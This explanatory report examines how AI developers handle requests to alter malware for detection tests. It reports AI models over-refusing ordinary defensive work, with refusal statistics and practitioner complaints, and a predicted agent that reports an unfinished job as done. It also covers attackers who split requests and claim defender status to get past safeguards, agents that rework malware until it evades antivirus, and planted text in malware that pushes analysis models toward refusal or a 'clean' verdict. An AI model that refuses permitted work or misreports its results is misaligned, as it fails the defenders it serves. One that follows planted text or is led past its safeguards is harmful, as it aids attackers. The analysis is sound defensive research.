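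A few months later, OpenAI banned accounts that apparently belonged to Russian-speaking criminal groups (OpenAI, *Cyber Operation*, 2025). ChatGPT had refused their direct requests for malicious programs but had given them smaller pieces of code, including some meant to hide malware from security products. The groups probably assembled these pieces elsewhere, a case of request segmentation. OpenAI found no evidence that they had gained any ability they could not have got from public sources.

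Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus products would not recognise it. The program was unfinished and could not yet compromise a device. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's safeguards.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that AI coding has sped up the development of malware that changes its form to avoid detection. Groups with suspected links to Russia used two malware families with AI-generated disguises in attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Google still described such uses as often experimental.

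The most serious case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, built a system of AI agents to maintain its malware. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's programs, rebuilt any that were caught, and repeated this until the products missed them. The system automated the work in request 4, for use against real targets. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies.

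Anthropic disrupted the operation and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. It concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders. A new detection rule used to slow attackers down because they had to rebuild their tools by hand, but a capable group could now, "at least in theory", rebuild them faster than defenders write new rules. The qualification is needed because Anthropic's account describes how the system worked but does not compare the group's pace with and without a model.

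These companies can report only the misuse they catch, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Their reports therefore show that attackers use models to rework malware, but not how often. They also suggest that attackers' gains from models have grown. In 2025 OpenAI saw people using ChatGPT to speed up familiar work, and by 2026 an espionage group had handed much of the cycle of detection and rebuilding to AI agents.

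### Does refusal matter if attackers have other tools?

One objection to refusing is that attackers can make variants without the assistant. They can use existing attack tools or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no provider can monitor or ban them. If these work as well as the assistant, H is close to zero and refusal only hurts defenders.

There is good evidence for part of this objection. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware in Ukraine that got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. Google also found a maturing criminal market in AI tools, including some that sellers advertised for creating or improving malware. Anthropic notes that anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI, which organise AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack. OpenAI found that its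 criminal users had gained nothing beyond public resources, as we would expect if the objection were right.

However, defenders can use substitutes too. If other tools cut H and B by the same proportion, the comparison between pH and (1 − p)B doesn't change, so the case for declining is as strong as before. The objection works only if attackers can replace the assistant more easily than defenders can. That may be true for some tools, because a criminal can use stolen or illegal software that a company's security team can't. For other tools, defenders have the advantage, since harmless test data is a partial substitute for them and useless to an attacker.

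Attackers also behave as though the substitutes are worse. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers working to get anonymous access to the paid versions of leading models. Stolen access appeals to them partly because they can work at someone else's expense and under someone else's name, but that does not explain why a group would pursue one particular unreleased model. The public frameworks do not replace a model either, because they need one to run, and some of the attackers who used them were also using Claude.

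The objection also assumes that help matters only if it gives people new abilities. Help with public material may still do that for an inexperienced attacker, because finding, understanding and combining the material takes skill. Anthropic reports that lone operators using AI attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier, though each technique may already have been public.

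Skilled attackers gain mainly speed and scale. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed problems but do so much faster and more widely. For malware, rebuilding time can matter a great deal. Suppose that security products take one day to catch each new variant, and the attacker then takes two days to make the next by hand. The attacker has an undetected program one day in three. If a model cuts the rebuilding time to ten minutes, the attacker has one almost all the time, without any new skills.

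How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on the request. The objection is correct for requests 1 and 2, because the answers give an attacker little help. It is also partly right about request 3 when a skilled person wants a single change to well-known malware, because that person could soon make the change alone. It is weakest for request 4, where a model saves the attacker time on every round. Refusing request 4 still only delays the attacker, and the delay will shrink as open-weight models improve, but during that delay the attacker has to work harder to evade a new detection rule.

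## What do AI developers' published rules say about such requests?

AI developers publish several kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product, and the company can suspend anyone who breaks it. Another document describes how the model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. Some developers also run safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and can block them. A user whose identity and work nobody has checked is subject to all of these at once, and they sometimes conflict.

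### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic has published the most specific rules on altering malware. In a 2026 post about Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories and described what its classifiers should do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware; defence evasion, including getting past antivirus and EDR software | Block |
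| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; red teaming; writing programs that exploit software flaws | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information about systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Malware reverse engineering; threat hunting; log analysis; setting up EDR software; education | Allow, although some blocks will happen by mistake |

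Reverse engineering means taking a program apart to learn what it does, and threat hunting means searching an organisation's records for intruders that triggered no alert. A user can therefore give Fable 5 a malicious file and ask what it does, but can't ask for a changed version of the file. If the changed version has to get past an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, the request falls under two prohibited items.

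The boundary between analysing malware and writing it is practical because a classifier can usually distinguish the two from the answer. But some ordinary work involves both. An analyst whose sample crashes before doing anything may want it repaired so that they can watch it run. Anthropic prohibits this repair as debugging malware, even though it allows the reverse engineering that the repair is for.

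Anthropic says the prohibited items offer little direct defensive benefit, are plainly criminal, or contribute to a very high degree of harm. In its view, attackers gain far more from all of them than defenders do. It admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as defence evasion, but prohibits these because they could do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

The potential for harm is a stronger reason than the frequency of evasion in attacks, because evasion could be common in attacks even if few of the people asking for help with it are attackers. If few are, the ban is justified only if the help benefits each attacker far more than each defender. That is plausible when a sample is reworked until a named product misses it, but more doubtful for a single change to an old, well-known program. The most permissive example policy from Linder and colleagues would allow such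 a change if the malware were of medium risk.

Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding a software flaw only if other widely available models cannot find it, since it is better to find and fix a flaw that many models can find. It makes no such exception for malware, so a trivial change to a ten-year-old sample is in the same category as a new program.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Once a researcher reports a flaw, the software's maker can fix it for every customer. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that this helps defenders more than attackers. A malware variant helps fewer people, because the tester can fix only their own detection rule.

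The way Anthropic classifies red teaming is also odd. Anthropic describes high-risk dual-use work as legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with what authorisation. That description could also fit altering a malware sample in an authorised purple-team exercise, yet Anthropic classes this as prohibited use. The company says it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them.

### Do the categories apply to newer models?

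Anthropic wrote the list for Fable 5 and warned that the classifiers might change. It has since released Fable 5.1 and, in November 2026, Fable 5.2, which it said has strong cybersecurity safeguards. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic lists building malware among the requests that the classifiers should pass to one of its Opus models, which answers instead.

The prohibition on modifying malware probably carries over to Fable 5.2, because each of these releases has kept safeguards against offensive cyber work. It is less certain that every item is still in the same category, because the boundaries have varied before. A mid-2026 help page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, defined prohibited use more narrowly, as activities that are almost always malicious and have little or no legitimate defensive application, such as writing ransomware.

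A variant made for a detection test fits that definition poorly. It may fit better under high-risk dual use, where the help page listed the development of offensive security tools. Opus and Sonnet blocked both categories by default for unverified users, but professionals could apply for an exemption only for dual-use work.

### What Anthropic's usage policy permits

As written, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more permissive than the classifier list. Its section on compromising computer systems bans using Claude to "create or distribute malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code" or to bypass endpoint protection without authorisation. The section exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test, as long as the activity is legal.

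The exemption is best read as covering new malware, so a security team may alter a sample to test its own systems. It applies to the whole section and includes both testing and tool development. A strict reader could still conclude that no authorisation makes creating malware acceptable, because that ban lacks the words "without authorization", which appear in the ban on bypassing endpoint protection.

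In a section on fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, Anthropic also prohibits generating content for malware, with no exemption for security testing. The section's heading suggests that Anthropic had criminals in mind, so this ban probably doesn't override the exemption above. A cautious security team would still want Anthropic to confirm this.

A tester can therefore be blocked while complying with the usage policy, and Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the policy. But the policy separately prohibits intentionally bypassing Claude's safeguards without Anthropic's permission. A tester who splits the task into innocent-looking pieces to get past the block would break this rule even if the planned test was allowed. The permitted route is to apply for verified access.

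### How Claude is meant to weigh a request

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and judgement the company wants Claude to have. It absolutely prohibits a few things, including cyber operations that are clearly intended for a harmful offensive purpose and could cause substantial damage. An ambiguous request for a detection test doesn't clearly have such a purpose, so Claude has to use judgement.

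Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best overall. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can do other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the potential harm is small or the benefits are large.

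This is an informal version of the expected-value test. Claude could explain why a detection rule is brittle even if half the people asking were attackers, since they would gain so little from the answer. Declining may be better when someone wants a sample reworked until a named product misses it, even if only a small share of the people asking are attackers.

The exercise gives no fixed answer for a single alteration to a working sample. Declining would be an easy choice for a self-spreading program that destroys data, but less so for an obsolete sample that can barely run on a modern computer. The constitution also allows context and stated reasons to change the answer in either direction, but warns that people may pose as professionals to get help. A user's claim to be a detection engineer therefore carries some weight, depending on what would happen if it were false.

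The constitution recommends thinking about policies rather than single replies, partly because a user can split a harmful request into smaller ones that seem harmless. If an assistant agreed to one more change whenever a user reported that the last one failed, it would in effect be accepting request 4.

If the classifiers work as intended, they block a request to modify malware whatever Claude would have concluded about it. When a request gets past them, the constitution still affects whether Claude declines it and how Claude answers. Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about declining all or part of a task, so it should not hand over a broken sample as though it were the one requested.

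### OpenAI's rules on harmful information and intent

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit malicious or abusive cyber activity and the compromise of another person's system. That wording does not rule out authorised tests of one's own defences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, is more detailed. It has no rule specifically about altering malware, so these requests fall under its more general rules.

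One of these covers information hazards, OpenAI's term for detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illegal or could harm people or property. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or insights that could increase the risk. Working malware isn't a list of steps, but it would be strange to forbid the steps and allow a program that does the same thing directly.

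Under another rule, the assistant should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. This is of limited help to a defender because it applies only if no other rule forbids the answer. In OpenAI's example, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods, and the assistant should describe them without detailed instructions, even though a thief could use the answer. Similarly, an assistant can explain why a detection rule is brittle by identifying the detail that makes it fragile and suggesting something sturdier, without giving a guide to evasion.

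OpenAI also forbids the assistant from asking about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. Under this rule, the assistant could not ask "are you really a defender?" and produce the variant if the user said yes. It could still ask which detection rule the user is testing, if the answer would help it choose useful test data.

If a user asks for prohibited help with a permissible goal, OpenAI wants the assistant to decline politely and suggest another way to reach the goal. In its example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the assistant offers help with appeals instead. Testing a detection rule is also a permissible goal, so this guidance would fit a request for a new malware variant well.

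OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on its models can override, from defaults, which they can change. The rules on information hazards and illicit behaviour are hard rules, so a security company cannot lift them by telling the model that all its customers are professionals.

OpenAI says written rules make a model's behaviour more predictable when it rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or how they will use an answer. Anthropic assumes the model has the same limited knowledge of the user, but its constitution relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target that its current models do not fully meet, so its written rules are only a rough guide to what ChatGPT will do.

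### Does OpenAI's transformation allowance cover malicious code?

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse content the user has supplied, even if it would normally decline to produce that content. The listed tasks include translating, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. This allowance might seem to support a requester who argues that altering malware is different from writing it because the user supplies the harmful material.

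OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a piece of content gains little from a transformed copy, and that many simpler tools could make the same transformation. Such transformations also have many legitimate uses. For example, a content moderator may need a threatening message translated, and refusing to translate it would not protect anyone.

None of OpenAI's examples of the allowance involves malicious code, so readers have to infer how it applies there. The assistant's output must come from the user's material "without adding new disallowed content or refining dangerous details". The assistant also may not fill in missing parts of harmful content or correct instructions meant for illegal activity.

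Summarising what a malicious program does, or classifying it by type, satisfies these conditions because the user gets an analysis of something they already have. Making a new variant doesn't satisfy them, because the assistant has to supply changes the user didn't have, and those changes may be the whole value of the answer to an attacker. Reworking a program until a security product misses it also improves its ability to evade detection, which makes it more dangerous.

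OpenAI's allowance for transformations depends on the transformation adding very little risk. A translated threat is no more threatening than the original, but a malware variant with exactly the same function can be more useful to an attacker if it gets past a rule that caught the original. The reason for the allowance therefore does not cover such a variant, even if the alteration is purely mechanical and seems to fit the word "transform". The possible objection that such an alteration adds nothing to what the program does resembles the argument in AMTSO's 2009 debate that a change without new function does not create new malware, but it does not address the added risk of evading detection.

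OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception, even for apparently legitimate research. OpenAI's allowance also covers only information, not actions, so it does not permit an assistant with access to a computer to run the altered program. OpenAI thus draws nearly the same line as Anthropic's classifier list, between analyzing a supplied sample and producing a new version of it.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes about teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's capabilities, along with smaller edits, but no change to this allowance, so the limits on it probably still apply.

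### Google's broader prohibition

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy prohibits generating or distributing content that facilitates malware. This clearly covers a new variant. Read literally, "facilitates" could also cover an explanation of a detection rule's weakness, but Google probably did not mean to ban ordinary defensive advice.

Under its policy, Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, among others, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A detection test could qualify, but Google decides, and the policy doesn't explain how Google would treat an unverified claim to be a tester. A defender planning such a test has less assurance than under Anthropic's usage policy, which explicitly exempts authorised testing.

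### The four requests under each set of rules

The table below applies these rules to the four requests when they come from an unverified user who shows no sign of malicious intent. "Explicit" means the developer's text names the activity, and "inferred" means the result depends on interpretation.

| Request | Anthropic's Fable 5 classifiers | Anthropic's usage policy | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Google's policy |
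|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain why a detection rule is brittle | Allow (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) | Help | Help without evasion instructions (inferred) | Probably allowed (inferred) |
| 2. Produce harmless test data | Allow (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) | Help | Help (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
| 3. Alter a working sample to see whether the rule still fires | Block (explicit) | Banned, but probably exempt in an authorised test (inferred) | Depends on the malware and the context | Decline (inferred) | Banned (explicit) unless Google makes an exception |
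| 4. Keep altering a sample until a named product misses it | Block on two grounds (explicit) | Same as request 3 | Usually decline | Decline (inferred) | Same as request 3 |

The developers' rules differ least on the first two requests, although none mentions these tasks specifically. Explaining a weak rule resembles the log analysis and EDR configuration that Anthropic calls benign. But explaining why a rule fails also, in a sense, gives information about evasion, which Anthropic prohibits. Anthropic doesn't specify where it draws the line between the two. Under every policy, explaining how to repair the rule is safer than listing ways to get past it.

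Requests for harmless test data should be easier to allow, although the data has to resemble malicious activity closely enough to trigger a detection rule, and a classifier could mistake it for real malicious activity. Anthropic's ban on malware doesn't cover such data, so blocking it would be an error under the company's own categories.

The rules conflict most over the third request, in which an authorised tester wants one altered sample. Anthropic's usage policy probably permits this, Claude may or may not agree to help, and the classifiers on Fable 5 should block it. A block stops the answer whatever the other rules allow. The usage policy then mainly affects what happens to the tester's account, and an honest request for a legitimate test should not count as a violation.

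Anthropic evidently wants Claude to help with detection engineering and malware analysis. The lowest tier of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for verified access, supports both, and for Fable 5 Anthropic classed malware reverse engineering as benign for everyone. An unverified engineer can ask for help reading a sample, writing a rule to catch it and searching the logs for signs of it. But the most direct way to test whether the rule would catch a modified version is to create one, which is the only part of the job that the classifiers are supposed to block.

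## What do refusals cost defenders?

A false refusal is a refusal or block of a legitimate request. How much the defender loses depends on how much worse their alternative is than the answer they wanted. They may spend an hour doing the work by hand, switch to another model, or do nothing. Most of the evidence comes from people who wanted to analyse an attack or secure a system, so it is a poor guide to what a defender loses when an assistant refuses to build a malware variant.

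### Refusals at a student competition

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, ran what they describe as the first systematic study of such refusals. They used 2,390 student prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition and studied three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They counted every refusal as an error because all the students were authorised defenders.

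| Group of prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With security-sensitive wording | 30.5% |
| Without such wording | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a sign | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
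| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Security-sensitive wording" means any of 11 words that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused prompts containing at least one of these words 2.72 times as often as prompts with none. The prompts with these words may also have asked for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they divided the prompts only by whether they contained one of the words.

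The words also explain fewer refusals than the ratio suggests. The published rates imply that only about 118 prompts contained one of the words, and that the models refused about 36 of these. The other 255 or so refusals, about seven-eighths of the total, were for prompts that contained none of them.

Campbell and colleagues found much the same when they trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier based only on whether a prompt had the sensitive words or a sign of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers concluded that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones.

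### Why did stating authorisation backfire?

The models refused prompts containing a sign of authorisation almost twice as often as other prompts. These signs included "blue team" and "authorized", as well as weaker ones such as "our network" and "competition".

Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they were asking for something sensitive, which would explain the higher refusal rate without any fault in the models. To check this, Campbell and colleagues had the prompts rewritten to remove the authorisation but keep the technical request. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, closing about four-fifths of the gap between these prompts and the others, so the statement of authorisation itself seems to have caused most of the extra refusals.

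The samples are small, though. The published rates imply between 100 and 140 prompts with a sign of authorisation, so the rewriting changed the outcome for about ten of them, and a model may answer an unchanged prompt differently on a second try. The study's most striking figure is even weaker evidence. Campbell and colleagues report that the models refused 50% of prompts that had both a sensitive word and a sign of authorisation, against 28.7% of those with only the word. These percentages fit five refusals out of ten prompts and 31 out of 108.

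They suggest that a justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised. But a claim of authorisation is a reason for suspicion only if attackers make it more often than defenders do, and a data set without attackers can't show whether they do. If both groups make the claim equally often, a model should ignore it, which these models apparently did not.

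### How far can the percentages be trusted?

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with software that searched each response for set phrases. Some phrases were plain refusals, such as "I can't help". Others were warnings, for example that something could be misused, so a complete answer with a caution at the end counted as a refusal. Such cautions are probably most common in answers about malware and attacks, which would inflate the refusal rates for the tasks where they are already highest.

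Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore regard their rates as upper bounds. That doesn't quite follow, because the software flagged only 12.2% of all the responses, so flagged ones must have been heavily overrepresented in the 200.

If the researchers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, their figures mean that 65 of the flagged responses and five of the unflagged ones were real refusals. At those rates, the whole data set would contain about 189 real refusals among the flagged responses and 105 among the much larger number of unflagged ones, or 12.3% of all responses. The overall rate could be about right even though the software was often wrong about individual responses. Rates for small groups of prompts would be much less reliable.

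The task labels are rough as well. Software assigned them by keyword and put any prompt that mentioned malware, a virus or ransomware under malware analysis. There was no category for building malware, so requests to write it would have been labelled malware analysis too. Campbell and colleagues don't say in their text how many prompts each task had, and the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could come from only seven refusals out of 16 prompts. The models refused to help secure a computer more often than they refused to discuss malware, which is odd, and a small group of unusual prompts may be the reason.

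Refusal rates could be higher or lower in a company's security team than in a student competition. Students work in a hurry and may phrase requests carelessly, while professionals handle more real malware. The study covers only single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often students got the answer on a second try or how long that took. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, which would have been the closest thing to a measure of how much refusals hinder defenders.

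The percentages may also not apply to the models of late 2026, which have different training and, in some cases, separate safeguard classifiers. Even so, all three models sometimes refused ordinary defensive work, and telling them the work was authorised did not reliably help.

### Complaints from practitioners in 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 is an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure in July. The security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events, and it first tried leading commercial models. This required sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish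 an incident responder from an attacker".

The team moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. It doesn't say how much time it lost by trying the commercial models first, so the delay from the refusals is unknown. A team with no alternative ready could have needed days instead of hours.

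Some people who commented on the case had something to gain from it, including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as saying that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an incident. The disclosure is more restrained and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

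TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that largely refused. Anthropic classes this kind of work as benign for Fable 5, so the refusals were mistakes by its own standard.

Other complaints concern smaller jobs. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had run into the same problem before, when trying to learn whether published attack code could be adapted to work against the company's services.

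*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a post by a red-team tester, describes a blocked question about new configuration options in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The tester applied for verified access and got it a few days later. That delay is an annoyance in routine work, but during an intrusion the access would come too late to help unless the team had applied beforehand.

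Unpredictable refusals are also harder for a security team to plan around than consistent ones. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports complaints that the same request can get a detailed answer one day, a cut-down one the next and a refusal on a third, even for users whose identity the provider has checked.

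TechTarget reports similar variation between models. The security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate whether attackers were exploiting a known Windows flaw, and many models refused. Most completed the investigation after the team described it differently, but one major model refused every version.

Antipov also quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, citing a TechCrunch report of 23 July 2026. Anley argues that it is hard to confirm a software flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because the flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. On this view, refusing to help with an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) also delays defence, because the software's maker doesn't know how urgently to fix the flaw or whether the fix works.

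Some researchers in Antipov's article use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code or writing small helper programs, and do not find refusals a serious obstacle. People who have never had a request blocked are unlikely to post about it, so published complaints can't show how common the problem is.

### The move to open-weight models

Several companies have responded by arranging to use more than one model. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security vendors founded in July 2026, has proposed a design that lets a security team switch models when one declines a task, according to TechTarget. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, as does SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems.

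*The safety penalty* (2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos, compares several ways a team can set up its models. A team that runs a model on its own hardware controls all the safeguards, but the hardware is expensive, can take months to obtain and needs specialist staff. Renting capacity removes much of that burden, although shared services may bring back the provider's filters. A team can also keep a commercial model for most work and send only refused requests to a smaller model of its own, but it then has to maintain two systems, which may interpret the same request differently.

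Refusals are only one reason for these expenses. Hugging Face said a second benefit was that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. In Antipov's article, Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that deals in unreported software flaws, says colleagues do their most sensitive work on local models to keep it confidential. TechTarget also cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, which is a reason to use several models even if none refuses.

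When defenders leave, a provider also loses the ability to monitor how they use a model, and attackers make up a larger share of the people who still send it security requests. This raises p, the malicious share of requesters in the expected-value test, and makes further refusals look more justified. A provider that sets its policy from its own usage data could mistake this effect of its false refusals for evidence that it should refuse more often.

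Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse. A single refusal rate treats a blocked log analysis during an intrusion the same as a blocked experiment when nothing is urgent. A team would learn much more by recording the task and the hours lost for each refusal.

### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

In 2026, some malware authors began trying to make language models refuse to analyze their files. They add text on an unrelated subject that developers train models to refuse. This text has no effect when the program runs, but if an analysis tool passes the file to a language model, the model reads the text along with the analyst's question. The malware authors hope the model will stop before it examines the malicious part.

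WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026 by the antivirus company ESET, reports such text in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. Other security companies found similar text in malicious software packages, some meant to provoke a refusal and some instructing the model to report that the file was clean. ESET's finding shows that the group expected its victims to use AI analysis. ESET does not report that the text stopped any tool from detecting the script.

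Planted text seems to work only some of the time. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques influenced the AI's analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers several kinds of planted instructions, so the success rate for provoking refusals may be quite different.

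*MARS* (2026) added instruction-like text to evidence about malicious files, gave this to three models, and found no clear effect. The share of malicious files the models caught rose by 3 percentage points with one method of analysis and fell by 1.5 with another. Both changes could be due to chance, although the second result is also compatible with a fall of nearly 8 points. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), planted text that played no part in the program had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in any of seven tests.

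When planted text makes a tool refuse, the damage depends mostly on what happens next. The attacker gains a little time if the tool treats the refusal as an unfinished analysis and passes the file to a person or another detector, but may get the file through if the tool treats the missing verdict as a clean result. Fetterman points out that planted text must be readable to have any influence, so defenders can always look for it, and recommends building tools that treat anything inside a sample as evidence.

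Campbell and colleagues raise a related concern that an AI agent responding to intrusions without supervision may meet a refusal, report the job as finished, and leave the system exposed. A person could rephrase the question or do the work by hand. They did not test any agents, so this is a prediction, but it is still a good reason for developers of such agents to make every refusal visible to a person.

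### What does refusing to build a variant cost?

None of these practitioners complains that a model refused to alter a malware sample for a detection test. They wanted to read malicious code, reconstruct an intrusion, fix their own product or confirm a flaw. Campbell and colleagues' prompts may include some requests to build malware, but their labels don't separate these from requests to analyse it. Even good evidence that defenders need help reading malware would not show that they need help altering it.

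The closest evidence concerns other offensive tools. Campbell and colleagues describe a student preparing for a competition who asked Llama for a program to try default passwords across a network, and the model refused. The example shows that defenders sometimes want attack tools for training, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use defence evasion. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much defenders lose when a model refuses.

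Anley's argument about exploits can be extended to variants. A tester who suspects that a detection rule is brittle must run a particular variant to be certain that it evades the rule. But someone who can read the rule often doesn't need that certainty. If the rule depends on a detail that the attacker can change, the maintainer can repair it without first using working malware to prove that it fails. A refusal probably harms defenders more when the tester can't inspect a product's detection method.

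The harm from a refusal also depends on timing. Hugging Face needed its analysis while it was responding to an intruder. Detection tests are usually planned, and teams in formal purple-team exercises may have weeks for them. A team on that schedule can build the variant by hand, find an existing one or apply for verified access. But a team writing rules against an attacker who changes malware every day may have no time for any of these, though it will also be collecting real variants as the attack continues.

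Small teams have the strongest complaint about refusals, because a company with one security engineer may drop the test, while a large company can assign somebody to make the variant. However, an engineer who can't make a variant may also be unable to contain one or check that it still works, so the value of the lost test is uncertain.

Researchers could directly measure how much refusals hinder defenders by having two similar teams test the same detection rules, one with variants made by a model and one with whatever else was available, and counting the gaps each team found and the hours it spent. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Until somebody does, both the case that refusing request 3 hinders defenders a lot and the case that it hinders them little rest on plausible argument.

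A badly enforced ban on building variants can hinder even defenders who never need one. Requests to explain what a malware sample does involve many of the same files and much of the same language as requests to modify it, so a classifier meant to block modification can also block analysis by mistake.

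## Can an assistant or its provider check that the requester is a defender?

Some developers' rules allow for authorised tests, so somebody has to establish that a requester is authorised. A user can describe their work in the conversation, and an operator, meaning a company that builds a product on the model, can describe its users in the product's standing instructions. An assistant can read both descriptions but can't verify either. The provider can check who holds the account, but its checks mostly concern identity, not the purpose of a particular request.

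### What a user says

A user's description of the test helps an assistant work out what kind of answer would be useful, but an attacker can write the same description.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code in 2025 against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

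The group used a false identity and also split its work into smaller requests, so nobody can tell how far the false identity would have got it alone. The group also relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, so this was not a case of malware mutation. But the false identity took almost no effort, and a model that Anthropic had trained extensively to avoid harm accepted it.

Anthropic eventually noticed the group because of its sustained activity, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, several per second. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. A single instance of Claude working on one small task could not have seen this pattern.

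An assistant should therefore give a claim of authorisation little weight. The older models that Campbell and colleagues studied seemed to treat such a claim as a warning sign, and an assistant should not do that either.

### What the operator says

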